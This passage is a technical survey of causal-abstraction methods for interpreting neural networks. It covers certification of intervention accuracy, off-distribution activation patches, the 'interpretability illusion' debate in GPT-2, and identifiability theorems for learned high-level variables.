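Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs, $\Pi$ is the distribution of interventions, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1. For interchange intervention accuracy, $Y$ is 1 if the output after the swap matches the prediction and 0 otherwise.

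If a researcher fixes the number of tests $n$ in advance, the observed average is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of $\theta$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. An error of at most five percentage points with 95% confidence, for example, requires 738 tests. The guarantee no longer holds if the researcher watches the results and stops when they look good.

Asiaee therefore uses intervals that are valid at every sample size simultaneously. In one version, for each possible value of $\theta$, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets against that value as the results arrive. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so the interval excludes any value against which the gambler does reach 20 dollars. This method needs far fewer tests when the scores vary little.

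The experiments show how much a score can depend on $\Pi$. Asiaee reduced one layer of a network that reads handwritten digits from 512 neurons to 256. Each test replaced each remaining neuron's value with probability $p$, using values from another image, and checked whether the original and reduced networks still agreed.

| How the layer was simplified | Agreement with $p = 0.5$ | Agreement with $p = 0.1$ |
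|---|---|---|
| Keeping the neurons that vary most | 69% | 99% |
| Merging neurons with learned linear maps | 56% | 98% |
| Keeping neurons at random | 52% | 95% |

With $p = 0.1$, the method could certify at least 90% agreement for all three. Certifying the first took 64 tests with the betting method and 1,141 with the simpler intervals. With $p = 0.5$, the method could not certify 90% agreement for any of them. Even randomly chosen neurons scored well under mild swaps, so a high score under those swaps is weak evidence that the simplification is good.

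The conclusion was similar for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where circuits with between 3 and 13 heads all recovered 96% or 97% of the clean behaviour on average. For the smallest circuit, 110 tests were enough to certify that it recovered at least 90%. The estimates are precise, but they are little reason to prefer one circuit to another.

Researchers can also use the method to focus on swaps that seem likely to fail. They draw some tests from $\Pi$ and the rest from a distribution of suspected failures, then reweight the results so that the average still applies to $\Pi$. In one experiment, this raised the number of tests needed to certify an already high score from 64 to 131, but it was more useful for finding failures.

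Asiaee says that this solves a problem of estimation, not identification. In the logic example, suppose $\Pi$ includes only the 36 pairs on which both models predict $r_s$. With enough tests, a researcher could correctly certify an accuracy above 99% for both the model with the finished answer and the model with $r$. To choose between the models, the researcher would have to change $\Pi$ to include pairs on which they disagree.

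## Patched states that the network never produces by itself

Even if both inputs in a patching experiment are ordinary sentences, the patched activations may be ones no input would produce. The theorems of causal representation learning assume that the same mixing function turns latent variables into measurements before and after an intervention. A patch can break this assumption, because the mixing function may not produce the patched activations from any latent values.

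### A patch that lands off the curve

Suppose two activations encode a single latent variable, an angle $\theta$ between 0° and 90°, as

$$a_1 = \cos\theta, \qquad a_2 = \sin\theta.$$

Unedited runs produce only states on a quarter circle of radius 1. If the base has $\theta = 90°$ and activations $(0, 1)$, and the source has $\theta = 0°$ and activations $(1, 0)$, then patching $a_1$ from the source into the base gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the circle.

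We can't say which angle this state encodes. On the quarter circle, three formulas for the angle always agree, but they disagree at $(1, 1)$:

| Formula for the angle | On natural states | At $(1, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\arccos a_1$ | $\theta$ | 0° |
| $\arcsin a_2$ | $\theta$ | 90° |
| $\arctan(a_2/a_1)$ | $\theta$ | 45° |

The later layers may therefore respond as if the patch had copied the source's angle, changed nothing, or moved the angle halfway. The output shows how those layers treat $(1, 1)$, but the difference between the formulas never affects a natural run.

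Geiger and colleagues swap in values from real runs, so each value is natural, but the combination may not be. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, a November 2025 paper by Satchel Grant and three colleagues, proves that this problem is nearly universal. Patching any set of coordinates between any two natural states always gives another natural state only if every combination of naturally occurring coordinate values is natural. If the natural states form a convex set, that set must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. If they form a disc, a ball or a tilted box, some patches land outside it.

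A new combination can be harmless. If the activations are a linear mixture of two correlated latents, a patch may pair a high value of one with a low value of the other for the first time, but the same linear formula still applies. Perfect interventions in the theorems also create such pairs when they cut a variable off from its parents.

### A direction that passes the test for the wrong reason

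A patch along a direction can change the output only if the base and source differ along that direction and the later computation responds to the difference. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that these two properties can come from unrelated components of the direction. They construct such a direction by adding a disconnected direction, which varies with the concept but doesn't affect the output, to a dormant one, which could affect the output but never varies.

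Their example is a network with one input $x$ and three hidden activations:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The output always equals the input. In these coordinates, $h_3$ carries the value of $x$, $h_1$ is disconnected and $h_2$ is dormant. With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, the patches give:

| State | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
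| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch $h_1$ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch $h_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch both $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch $h_3$ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt 2$ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last patch has the same effect on the output as patching $h_3$, without changing $h_3$. The inputs differ by 4 in $h_1$, and the patch spreads this difference equally over $h_1$ and $h_2$. This moves $h_2$ from 0 to 2, a value it never takes in a natural run. Patching $h_1$ and $h_2$ together has no effect on the output, because the source also has $h_2 = 0$.

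### The illusion in language models

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small. The layer multiplies its 3,072 neuron activations by a matrix to get 768 numbers, which it adds to the residual stream, the running total that carries information from layer to layer. At least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity therefore have no effect on the layer's output.

They chose the MLP in layer 8 because it lies between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Mover Heads, and because Wang and colleagues had found that it did not contribute significantly to indirect object identification. They used distributed alignment search to train one direction in the MLP's neurons, and another in the residual stream after the layer, to carry the position signal. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed, with the share of answers it flipped in brackets. When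 a patch removes more than 100%, the network favours the wrong name on average.

| What the patch replaces | Neurons of the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | −8% (0.0%) | 124% (54.8%) |
| The trained direction | 47% (4.2%) | 141% (74.8%) |
| Only the connected part of the direction | 14% (0.2%) | 128% (63.1%) |
| Only the disconnected part | 0% (0.0%) | 14% (0.4%) |

In the MLP, patching one direction removed nearly half the logit difference, but patching all the neurons slightly increased it. Most of the effect also depended on the disconnected part of the direction. The residual stream showed neither pattern. ("Disconnected" is only approximate there, since it means having no effect on where three Name Movers direct their attention, and other heads also use the residual stream.)

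The trained residual direction passed another check. Makelov and colleagues calculated, without using the search, which direction most affects the Name Movers' choice between the two names. The calculated direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the trained one, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

They tested all the directions on new names and sentence templates, so simple overfitting doesn't explain the result. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. This suggests that the direction in the MLP depends less on what the layer has learned than on the layer's position in the network.

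They expect the effect to be common in any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Some direction in the layer's neuron activations can usually write to the residual stream direction that the components use. The activations also usually vary with the signal along another direction, because the layer takes the residual stream as input. The search only has to add these two activation directions together.

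The effect was stronger in factual recall. In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) trained a separate direction in GPT-2 XL for each of 40 pairs of facts. One patch, for example, might make the network place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These patches often worked, but they had no effect when the researchers kept only the connected part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP layer did almost nothing.

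This helps explain why ROME, which changes a fact by adding a simple (rank-1) matrix to one layer's weights, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, as other researchers had found. Makelov and colleagues showed that an edit along a single direction closely reproduces ROME's effect in layers 20 to 35, and that this edit fails almost completely without its disconnected part. A successful fact edit is therefore poor evidence that the layer stored the fact.

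### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such directions exist but reject the word "illusion". They see no reason why a distributed representation should exclude dimensions that don't affect the next layer, since activations naturally vary along them.

The small network supports their view in one respect. Replace its first two coordinates with

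$$r_1 = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{h_2 - h_1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The output is then $\sqrt 2\,r_1 + \sqrt 2\,r_2 + h_3$, which is $x - x + x$ on every natural run. In these coordinates no component is dormant; the first two terms cancel on natural runs. Patching $r_1$ changes only the first term, so the output becomes $5 - 1 + 1 = 5$. Makelov and colleagues had already pointed out this rotation.

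Wu and colleagues also argue in their reply that the test for illusions rejects the correct direction, $(0, 0, 1)$. The connected part of this direction is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. When they patch with this shorter vector, the output moves only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. But Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a vector of length 1. If we rescale the connected part to that length, the output is 5 and the correct direction passes. The supposedly illusory direction also passes, because the network has a single output and every connected part points along $(0, 2, 1)$. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this example. It may still be informative in GPT-2, where the connected part of the MLP direction varied much less between the two name orders than the disconnected part did.

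Their criticism of the experiments is partly convincing. They consider flipping 4.2% of answers a failure to find the variable, because GPT-2 small gets 91.6% of these sentences right and their own searches routinely score much higher, for example about 85% in Alpaca. They also note that a patch can remove half the logit difference without changing any answers, as when it lowers a name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a single component rarely determines the answer, and that three components with this much effect would together change it.

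The criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. The experiment trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so it could not test whether the directions generalised. The high-level model was also trivial, since it only returned the source's answer.

Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version. The conference version keeps the word "illusion" but says the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. It recommends searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the patch, and checking more than the final output.

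In the full paper, Makelov and colleagues admit that the true explanation of a network is hard to define. They still doubt that the MLP contains two strong signals that cancel almost exactly, particularly since the same effect appears with random weights. They also object to coordinates that mix different components, because attention heads and MLP layers tend to do different jobs.

Nobody disputes that this edit to the MLP changes the answer, but that doesn't show that the MLP normally passes the position signal to the Name Movers. The −8% result for the whole layer is good evidence that it doesn't, so calling that interpretation an "illusion" seems fair.

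### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common methods move activations from natural states. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they added the average difference between two conditions to the activations, and separately replaced activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. They also repeated the search for price variables in Alpaca. They measured the earth mover's distance between edited and natural activations, which is the smallest average distance that points in one set must move to match the other. For all three methods, the edited activations were farther from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

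They don't conclude that the methods are invalid, because a large distance may have no effect on later layers. They call a divergence $v$ behaviourally null for a later computation $\psi$ if

$$\psi(h + v) = \psi(h)$$

for every state $h$ under consideration. The small network has an example. Patching $h_3$ gives $(1, 0, 5)$, which never occurs naturally because $h_1$ and $h_3$ are always equal. But $h_1$ has no effect on the output, so the mismatch is harmless. Patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt 2$ also gives an unnatural state, $(3, 2, 1)$, and here the unnatural value of $h_2$ produces the entire effect.

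Divergence can also be harmless when the later layers do use the activation. Suppose these layers use $b$ only through its sign, and $a$ and $b$ are both 1 on some inputs and both 5 on others. Copying $b$ from the first kind of input into the second gives the new combination $(a, b) = (5, 1)$, but the sign of $b$ and the output stay the same.

Harmful divergence can activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural states. They construct a network with four activations and three later units:

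$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\\
u_2 &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5),\\
u_3 &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).
\end{aligned}$$

The network answers "A" if the units' sum is positive and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural states. Adding the difference between the class averages, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, should turn a B into an A:

| State | $h$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Answer |
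|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A | $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A | $(0, 1, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B | $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B | $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the edit | $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the edit | $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits succeed, but the first works only through $u_3$, which is zero on every natural state. A researcher who looked only at the answers would have no reason to suspect this.

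Such an edit can also change the output only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a context signal and a third answer, "C". No natural state gives "C" when the signal is below 1, but the first edited state gives it whenever the signal is above 0.75. A researcher who tested only signals of 0.75 or less would miss the problem, and nobody can test a language model in every context. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence that isn't behaviourally null, varying the context, and checking for units that become active only after an edit.

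They also suggest moving edited states back towards natural ones. In the example, projecting the first edited state onto the nearest mixture of natural A states gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, and the answer returns to "B". They take this to confirm that the divergence caused the original success. But $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$ is the average of the two A states and isn't a natural state itself. The network does not classify it as A, so this check can reject an edit that moves the state exactly to the class average.

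### Training patches to stay close to natural states

Another remedy is to penalise divergence during distributed alignment search. Grant and colleagues use the counterfactual latent loss, which Grant had introduced earlier. For each swap, it takes a target $h_{CL}$ from natural runs in which the high-level variables already have the values that the swap should produce. If a swap in the three-digit network should give a partial sum of 9 with $z = 3$, for example, the input $(4, 5, 3)$ could supply the target. The loss is

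$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{DAS} + \epsilon\left(\tfrac12\lVert \hat h - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h, h_{CL})\right),$$

where $\mathcal L_{DAS}$ is the usual loss for wrong answers, $\hat h$ is the patched state and $\epsilon$ controls the strength of the penalty. If several natural runs qualify, the target is their average.

In the Alpaca experiment, small values of $\epsilon$ reduced the divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy, so at least some of the divergence wasn't needed for the swaps to succeed.

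The other tests used artificial activations with two meaningful features and 16 dimensions of noise. Here Grant and colleagues replaced the usual loss with the penalty, which they applied only to the subspaces aligned with the features. The distance from natural states along the two features fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The alignments also worked better on classes they had not been trained on.

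Across 30 alignments, divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on new classes. This is suggestive, but the alignments came from three different training objectives, which may have affected accuracy in other ways. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial tasks are narrow and that the loss doesn't distinguish harmful from harmless divergence. A small remaining distance can still activate a hidden pathway.

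### When divergence matters for identifying variables

An edit that uses a hidden pathway may be good enough if the aim is only to control the output and the edit works in the relevant contexts. But it is poor evidence that the network uses a particular variable in ordinary runs.

The effect of harmless divergence on the identifiability theorems also depends on which layer the analyst studies. The divergence disappears at a later layer whose activations don't depend on it, so it need not affect an analysis of that layer, but it can mislead an analysis of the edited layer. The small network's natural states lie on a line, but patching $h_3$ with different sources makes $h_1$ and $h_3$ vary separately. An analyst who fitted latent variables to these activations would need two, although the output depends on only one of them.

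Requiring every patched state to be natural would be too strict. If sentiment and topic always change together, a researcher can separate them only by creating a combination that no natural run contains, and the counterfactual latent loss has no target for it. The researcher then has to assume that the later layers process the new combination as they process familiar ones. If the combination occurs in some other text, the researcher can test this assumption by comparing the patched run's later activations with those of an ordinary run on that text.

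Keeping patched states close to natural ones would not be enough to identify the variables either. In their proof, Sutter and colleagues choose an unused activation vector that gives whatever answer the high-level model predicts. If small changes to a natural state don't affect its answer, uncountably many unused vectors close to it give the same answer. An unrestricted alignment map could therefore send the swaps for $x + y$ to vectors near natural states, and another could do the same for $y + z$.

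## Which sets of interventions would be enough

Researchers can always respond to an ambiguous result by running more edits. If they could try every possible edit to a layer's activations and record every output, they would know the complete map from those activations to the output, even for states that no input produces.

### When every edit is already known

The case is easiest to work out if the map is linear. Take three activations and three outputs:

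$$y_1 = a_1 + a_2, \qquad y_2 = a_1 + 2a_2 + a_3, \qquad y_3 = a_2 + a_3,$$

or $y = Wa$ for short. Overwriting the activation $a_j$ with the value $k$ changes the outputs by

$$y' - y = (k - a_j)\,w_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the $j$-th column of $W$. Three edits, one per activation, therefore reveal the whole matrix, and we can calculate the result of every other edit from it.

The three outputs depend on only two combinations of the activations, so it is natural to say that the layer has two variables. But there are many ways to choose them:

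| | One description | Another description |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | $z_1 = a_1 + a_2$, $z_2 = a_2 + a_3$ | $z_1' = a_1 + 2a_2 + a_3$, $z_2' = a_1 - a_3$ |
| Outputs | $y_1 = z_1$, $y_2 = z_1 + z_2$, $y_3 = z_2$ | $y_1 = \tfrac12(z_1' + z_2')$, $y_2 = z_1'$, $y_3 = \tfrac12(z_1' - z_2')$ |
| Raising $a_1$ by 1 | Raises $z_1$ by 1 | Raises both variables by 1 |
| Predicted change in the outputs | $(1, 1, 0)$ | $(1, 1, 0)$ |

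The two descriptions agree about every edit, because the new variables are just the sum and difference of the old ones. In general, if $W$ has rank $r$, we can write it as $W = BC$, where $C$ turns the activations into $r$ variables $z = Ca$ and $B$ turns the variables into outputs. For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $M$,

$$W = BC = (BM^{-1})(MC),$$

so the variables $Mz$ predict every edit as well as $z$ does. The edits determine how many variables there are and which directions in activation space have no effect (here, $(1, -1, 1)$). They say nothing about $M$, and we have no more edits to try.

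The last step of a language model is close to this case. Apart from a normalisation, it multiplies a vector of activations by a matrix of weights to get the logits. Anyone can read that matrix from the model's files without running any edits, but the matrix doesn't identify any combinations of activations as the variables.

A nonlinear map has the same ambiguity, since we can rewrite the later computation in any coordinates we like. But it gives us more to work with if we are willing to add a requirement. Suppose we require the output to be a sum of separate contributions, one from each variable. With a linear map, all coordinates satisfy this. With the output

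$$y = \max(0, z_1) + \max(0, z_2),$$

they don't. Starting from zero, raising $z_1' = z_1 + z_2$ by 2 gives an output of 2, and raising $z_2' = z_1 - z_2$ by 2 gives an output of 1. Raising both gives 2, whereas separate contributions would add up to 3. We can therefore reject $z_1'$ and $z_2'$ and keep $z_1$ and $z_2$. The edits supplied the evidence, but the requirement came from us.

### Interventions on groups of variables

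Most theorems that recover every latent variable require interventions that target each one separately. In *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025) study how much we can recover if the interventions target several latents at once. Like Brehmer and colleagues, they use before-and-after pairs, but each perfect intervention targets a random, unknown group of latents instead of a single one.

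They prove that every model that fits the pairs contains the same coarser causal model. To find out how coarse it is:

1. For each group that the interventions target, list the latents that stay unaffected. These are the ones that are neither in the group nor downstream of it.
2. Put two latents in the same block if every list contains both of them or neither.
3. Draw an arrow from one block to another if any latent in the one is a parent of any latent in the other.

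The example has five latents. Latent 5 is a cause of latent 3, which is a cause of latent 4. Each intervention targets latent 3 alone, latents 3 and 4, or latents 4 and 5.

| Target | Affected | Unaffected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 5 |
| 4 and 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 |

Latents 1 and 2 are unaffected in every row, latents 3 and 4 are affected in every row, and latent 5 is unaffected only in the top two rows. The blocks are therefore $\{1, 2\}$, $\{3, 4\}$ and $\{5\}$, with an arrow from $\{5\}$ to $\{3, 4\}$.

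Latent 5 has its own block, even though no intervention targets it alone, because some interventions change it, others don't, and no other latent changes under exactly the same ones. Latents 1 and 2 share a block because no intervention changes either of them, and adding more pairs of the same three kinds would never separate them.

As in Brehmer and colleagues' theorem, the analyst can sort the pairs without labels, here by which latents stay unaffected. For each sorted set, any rival model must have a matching block of latents that never changes within that set. The overlaps between these blocks, and the latents outside them, then give the finer division.

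A further theorem also isolates latent 3. Interventions on $\{3\}$ and on $\{3, 4\}$ leave the same latents unaffected, so that rule can't distinguish them. But latent 3 is a target in both cases, so its new value is always independent of the old state. The new value of latent 4 can depend on the old state, because latent 4 keeps its old noise term when latent 3 is the only target. If latent 3 is a single real number, this difference is enough to recover it up to a rescaling. However, the theorem doesn't extend the causal graph, so we still don't learn how latent 3 relates to latent 4.

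The results assume continuous latents, a smooth mixing function with a smooth inverse, and a causal graph that accounts for every independence among the latents. Li and colleagues claim only that the data determine the coarser model, not that they have a method for finding it. Their one demonstration is a toy problem.

They name activation patching as one source of such pairs. The theorem suits patching in one way, since a patch often changes several latents and the researcher rarely knows which. But the theorem also requires the intervention to replace every latent in the group with a value that doesn't depend on the old ones. In the rotated example from earlier, patching $a_1$ changes both $c_1$ and $c_2$ but preserves their sum, so their new values depend on the old ones and the patch isn't a perfect intervention on the two latents.

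Copying the layer's entire vector from a random source would replace both latents completely, but it would also replace everything else in the layer. Every pair would then have the same unaffected latents, so we could not divide the layer into blocks. A researcher could get different patterns by patching different heads or text positions and observing a later layer. This would work if each location held whole latents, an assumption much like the one behind editing whole blocks of coordinates.

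### One target at a time

In *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*, Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve (2023) avoid the remixing problem by looking for a high-level cause $Z$ that explains how interventions change a single target number $Y$, instead of looking for all the hidden variables. They work with simulations, such as models of physical systems, that may have thousands of variables.

The interventions are shifts, where $i_k$ is the amount added to the variable $X_k$. The method learns two sets of weights,

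$$Z = \tau^{\top} X, \qquad j = \omega^{\top} i,$$

where $\tau$ defines the cause and $\omega$ translates the low-level shifts into a single shift $j$ of $Z$. The high-level model is $Y = \alpha Z + \beta + \text{noise}$. The reduction is exact if this model gives the right joint distribution of $Z$ and $Y$ for almost every shift.

For a chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$ in which every variable equals its parent plus noise, the exact reduction is

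$$Z = X_3, \qquad j = i_1 + i_2 + i_3.$$

The cause is $X_3$ alone, because everything that reaches $Y$ goes through it. The translation gives all three shifts equal weight, because a shift anywhere in the chain reaches $X_3$ in full.

The uniqueness theorem covers linear systems of the form

$$X = AX + U + i,$$

where the noise terms $U_k$ are independent and normal with positive variance. The variables that make up the target must not influence the others. The shifts must either fill a region around zero, or include the unshifted case and at least as many linearly independent shifts as there are variables outside the target. Then there is exactly one exact reduction with a single linear cause, up to a multiplicative constant:

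$$\tau^{\top} = \tau_0^{\top}(I - A_{00})^{-1}A_{0\Omega}, \qquad \omega^{\top} = \tau^{\top}(I - A_{\Omega\Omega})^{-1}.$$

Here $\tau_0$ holds the weights that define $Y$. The blocks of $A$ hold the influences among the target's variables ($A_{00}$), among the other variables ($A_{\Omega\Omega}$), and from the other variables to the target's ($A_{0\Omega}$). $\tau$ weights each variable by the part of its effect on $Y$ that doesn't pass through other candidate causes, and $\omega$ weights each variable by its total effect on $Y$.

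Averages are enough to show why the answer is unique. The shifts change the average of $Y$ by known amounts, and with enough independent shifts this fixes $\omega$ up to scale. A shift $i$ also changes the average of $Z$ by $\tau^{\top}(I - A_{\Omega\Omega})^{-1}i$. This must equal $\omega^{\top}i$ for every shift, which fixes $\tau$.

The argument fails if some variables never receive a shift. Suppose the researcher shifts only $X_1$ in the chain. Then $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ all change by the full amount of the shift, each predicts $Y$ up to independent noise, and any of the three could be the cause of $Y$.

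This theorem is consistent with the linear limit case. With a single output, $W$ has only one row, so $r = 1$, the matrix $M$ is a single number, and the variable is determined except for its scale.

The drawback is that what counts as a variable depends on the target. If GPT-2 small were linear and we took the logit difference in indirect object identification as the target, a reduction with one cause would return a weighted sum of the position and token signals. This answer would be correct and unique, but it would not separate the two signals.

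Kekić and colleagues also allow several causes, provided that they are independent and are computed from separate sets of low-level variables. Among exact reductions with the largest possible number of causes, the answer is again unique up to order and scale, as long as effects on $Y$ along different paths don't cancel exactly. In a simulation of four masses joined by springs, they chose the speed of the centre of mass along a diagonal as the target. The method identified the horizontal and vertical speeds of the centre of mass as the two causes and weighted the shifts to each mass in proportion to how heavy it was, as classical mechanics predicts.

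The requirement of separate low-level variables would be hard to meet in the GPT-2 example, where the same four heads output both signals.

*Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to nonlinear systems. The low-level mechanisms and both translations can be nonlinear, but each variable's noise must still be additive and have a suitable distribution, such as the normal distribution. The high-level model remains linear, with a nonzero effect of $Z$ on $Y$. If an exact reduction exists for all possible shifts, it is unique up to scale and an added constant.

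The theorem doesn't guarantee that a given system has an exact reduction, although the paper constructs a family of nonlinear systems that do. The experiments study programs trained to balance a pendulum and to play table tennis with a robot arm. The researchers added small random shifts to the programs' actions and used the total reward as the target. They didn't shift the states of the environment, which were also candidates for the cause, so the uniqueness theorem doesn't strictly cover these experiments.

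Shifting activations in a language model is easy. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 activations at each position, so 768 independent shifts plus the unshifted runs would satisfy the counting condition for one layer and position. The activations have no noise of their own, but this seems a minor problem for uniqueness because the argument from averages doesn't require noise. Linearity is a bigger problem, because a linear reduction could describe the network's response to small shifts around a particular input, but its weights might be quite different for another input.

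### Factors with anchors

The methods described so far start from interventions on latents or from a chosen target. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, 2026) start from the measured variables alone and try to learn the high-level model without a hypothesis to test. They also require that the measured variables influence one another only through a smaller number of latent factors. In the linear example above, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ influence the three outputs only through $z_1$ and $z_2$.

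They first show what an edit to a measured variable does to the factors. Suppose a factor $Z_3$ is the sum of two neurons, $X_4$ and $X_6$, where $X_4$ copies the factor $Z_1$ and $X_6$ copies the factor $Z_2$. Normally $Z_3 = Z_1 + Z_2$. If we fix $X_4$ at 5, then

$$Z_3 = 5 + Z_2.$$

The hard edit to the neuron cuts $Z_3$ off from one of its parents but leaves the other connected. To set $Z_3$ to a fixed value, we would have to fix both $X_4$ and $X_6$. Saulus and colleagues prove that, in their setting, every hard edit to measured variables corresponds to a definite, usually partial, edit to the factors, and that the high-level model correctly predicts its consequences.

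That result assumes the factors are known. To make them unique, Saulus and colleagues require each factor to have two kinds of anchor. An in-anchor is a measured variable that influences that factor and no other, and an out-anchor is a measured variable that only that factor influences. Researchers don't need to know in advance which variables are anchors.

In the linear example, the influences are:

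| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | Yes | Yes | No |
| $a_2$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $a_3$ | No | Yes | Yes |

The in-anchors are $a_1$ for $z_1$ and $a_3$ for $z_2$, and the out-anchors are $y_1$ and $y_3$. The row for $a_1$ therefore lists exactly the outputs that $z_1$ influences, and the row for $a_3$ lists exactly those that $z_2$ influences. The activation $a_2$ feeds both factors, so its row combines the other two.

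We can find the anchors from the table itself. An in-anchor's row is minimal, meaning no other nonempty row marks a proper subset of its outputs. Likewise, an out-anchor's column is minimal among the nonempty columns. From the minimal rows and columns, we know what each factor influences and what influences it, so the division into factors is unique up to their order.

The rival variables $z_1'$ and $z_2'$ don't meet the requirements, because no activation influences only $z_2'$ and no output depends only on it. The rival description also requires the effects of $a_1$ on $y_3$ along two paths, $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, to cancel exactly, which the theory assumes doesn't happen.

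The connections don't determine the factors' values, since any factor could use a different scale. If each factor is a weighted sum of its parents plus a constant, and each has an out-anchor, only its scale and the constant remain undetermined. Otherwise, each factor is determined only up to an invertible transformation that doesn't involve the other factors.

The theorem depends heavily on the anchors. An out-anchor is a measured variable that depends on only one factor, apart from noise. Saulus and colleagues argue that some neurons in a large network may contribute to only one concept even if most contribute to many. This is plausible for some concepts, but the theorem requires anchors of both kinds for every factor. If a network spreads all its variables over many neurons, there may be no anchors until someone finds better coordinates.

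Interventions are not always necessary. According to a 2022 result by Lopez and colleagues, which Saulus and colleagues use, data collected without interventions determine the causal graph of such a system if each factor has at least two parents, there are no unmeasured common causes, and the graph accounts for every independence in the data.

The simulations were consistent with this. With 64 variables, six factors and linear mechanisms, the average correlation between learned and true factors was 0.83 when Saulus and colleagues trained the method on unedited data alone, and 0.81 when they included interventions. The average was also 0.83 over 13 settings in which at least one direction of influence (from variables to factors or back) was linear.

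A correlation of 0.83 is hard to interpret without a baseline. In six of these settings, Saulus and colleagues rotated the learned factors at random before scoring them. This lowered the scores from 0.73–0.93 to 0.58–0.65, so the method recovered the individual factors and not just the space they span. When both directions of influence were nonlinear, the ordinary correlation was about 0.63, while a measure that ignores nonlinear rescaling gave 0.70 with 16 variables and 0.79 with 64. Saulus and colleagues gave the method the correct number of factors in every simulation and don't yet know how it behaves with the wrong number.

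They also tried it on five small networks that decide whether a number below one million is divisible by six. Each network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons. This time they did use interventions, clamping each of the 96 neurons in turn to a value drawn at random from its usual distribution and running 500 inputs each time. This resample ablation of single neurons produced 48,000 edited runs, in addition to 200,000 ordinary ones.

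A person might solve the task by checking divisibility by two and by three, so the researchers compared the three learned factors with those concepts. The table shows the best match for each concept, on the measure that ignores nonlinear rescaling:

| Concept | Best match with a learned factor |
|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.55 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.32 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.16 |
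| Divisible by 5 (control) | 0.14 |
| Divisible by 7 (control) | 0.07 |
| Divisible by 11 (control) | 0.03 |

The networks clearly distinguish even numbers from odd ones. But this depends only on the last digit, which is part of the input, so a network with random weights might produce a similar factor. Divisibility by six is the answer itself, so only divisibility by three and the sum of the digits would reveal an intermediate calculation, and the evidence for them is much weaker. Saulus and colleagues point out that a low score might mean only that the network solves the problem in an unexpected way.

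We also can't conclude from the theorem that the factors are unique in this case. In these networks, every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next, so all the rows for a layer are identical. The exact graph has just two factors, one between each pair of neighbouring hidden layers, which we already knew. A third factor can appear only if the method treats some connections as absent. The neurons in the first layer also share a cause, the input, which is not one of the 96 variables. The factors may still be a useful summary.

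Saulus and colleagues haven't yet tested whether editing the learned factors changes a network's answers as the high-level model predicts. Passing this test would be strong evidence for a method that finds its variables without having them specified in advance.

### Redundant pathways

Sometimes a few more edits are enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network that copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, to two components $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either component is 1. Either pathway alone would be enough to produce the output.

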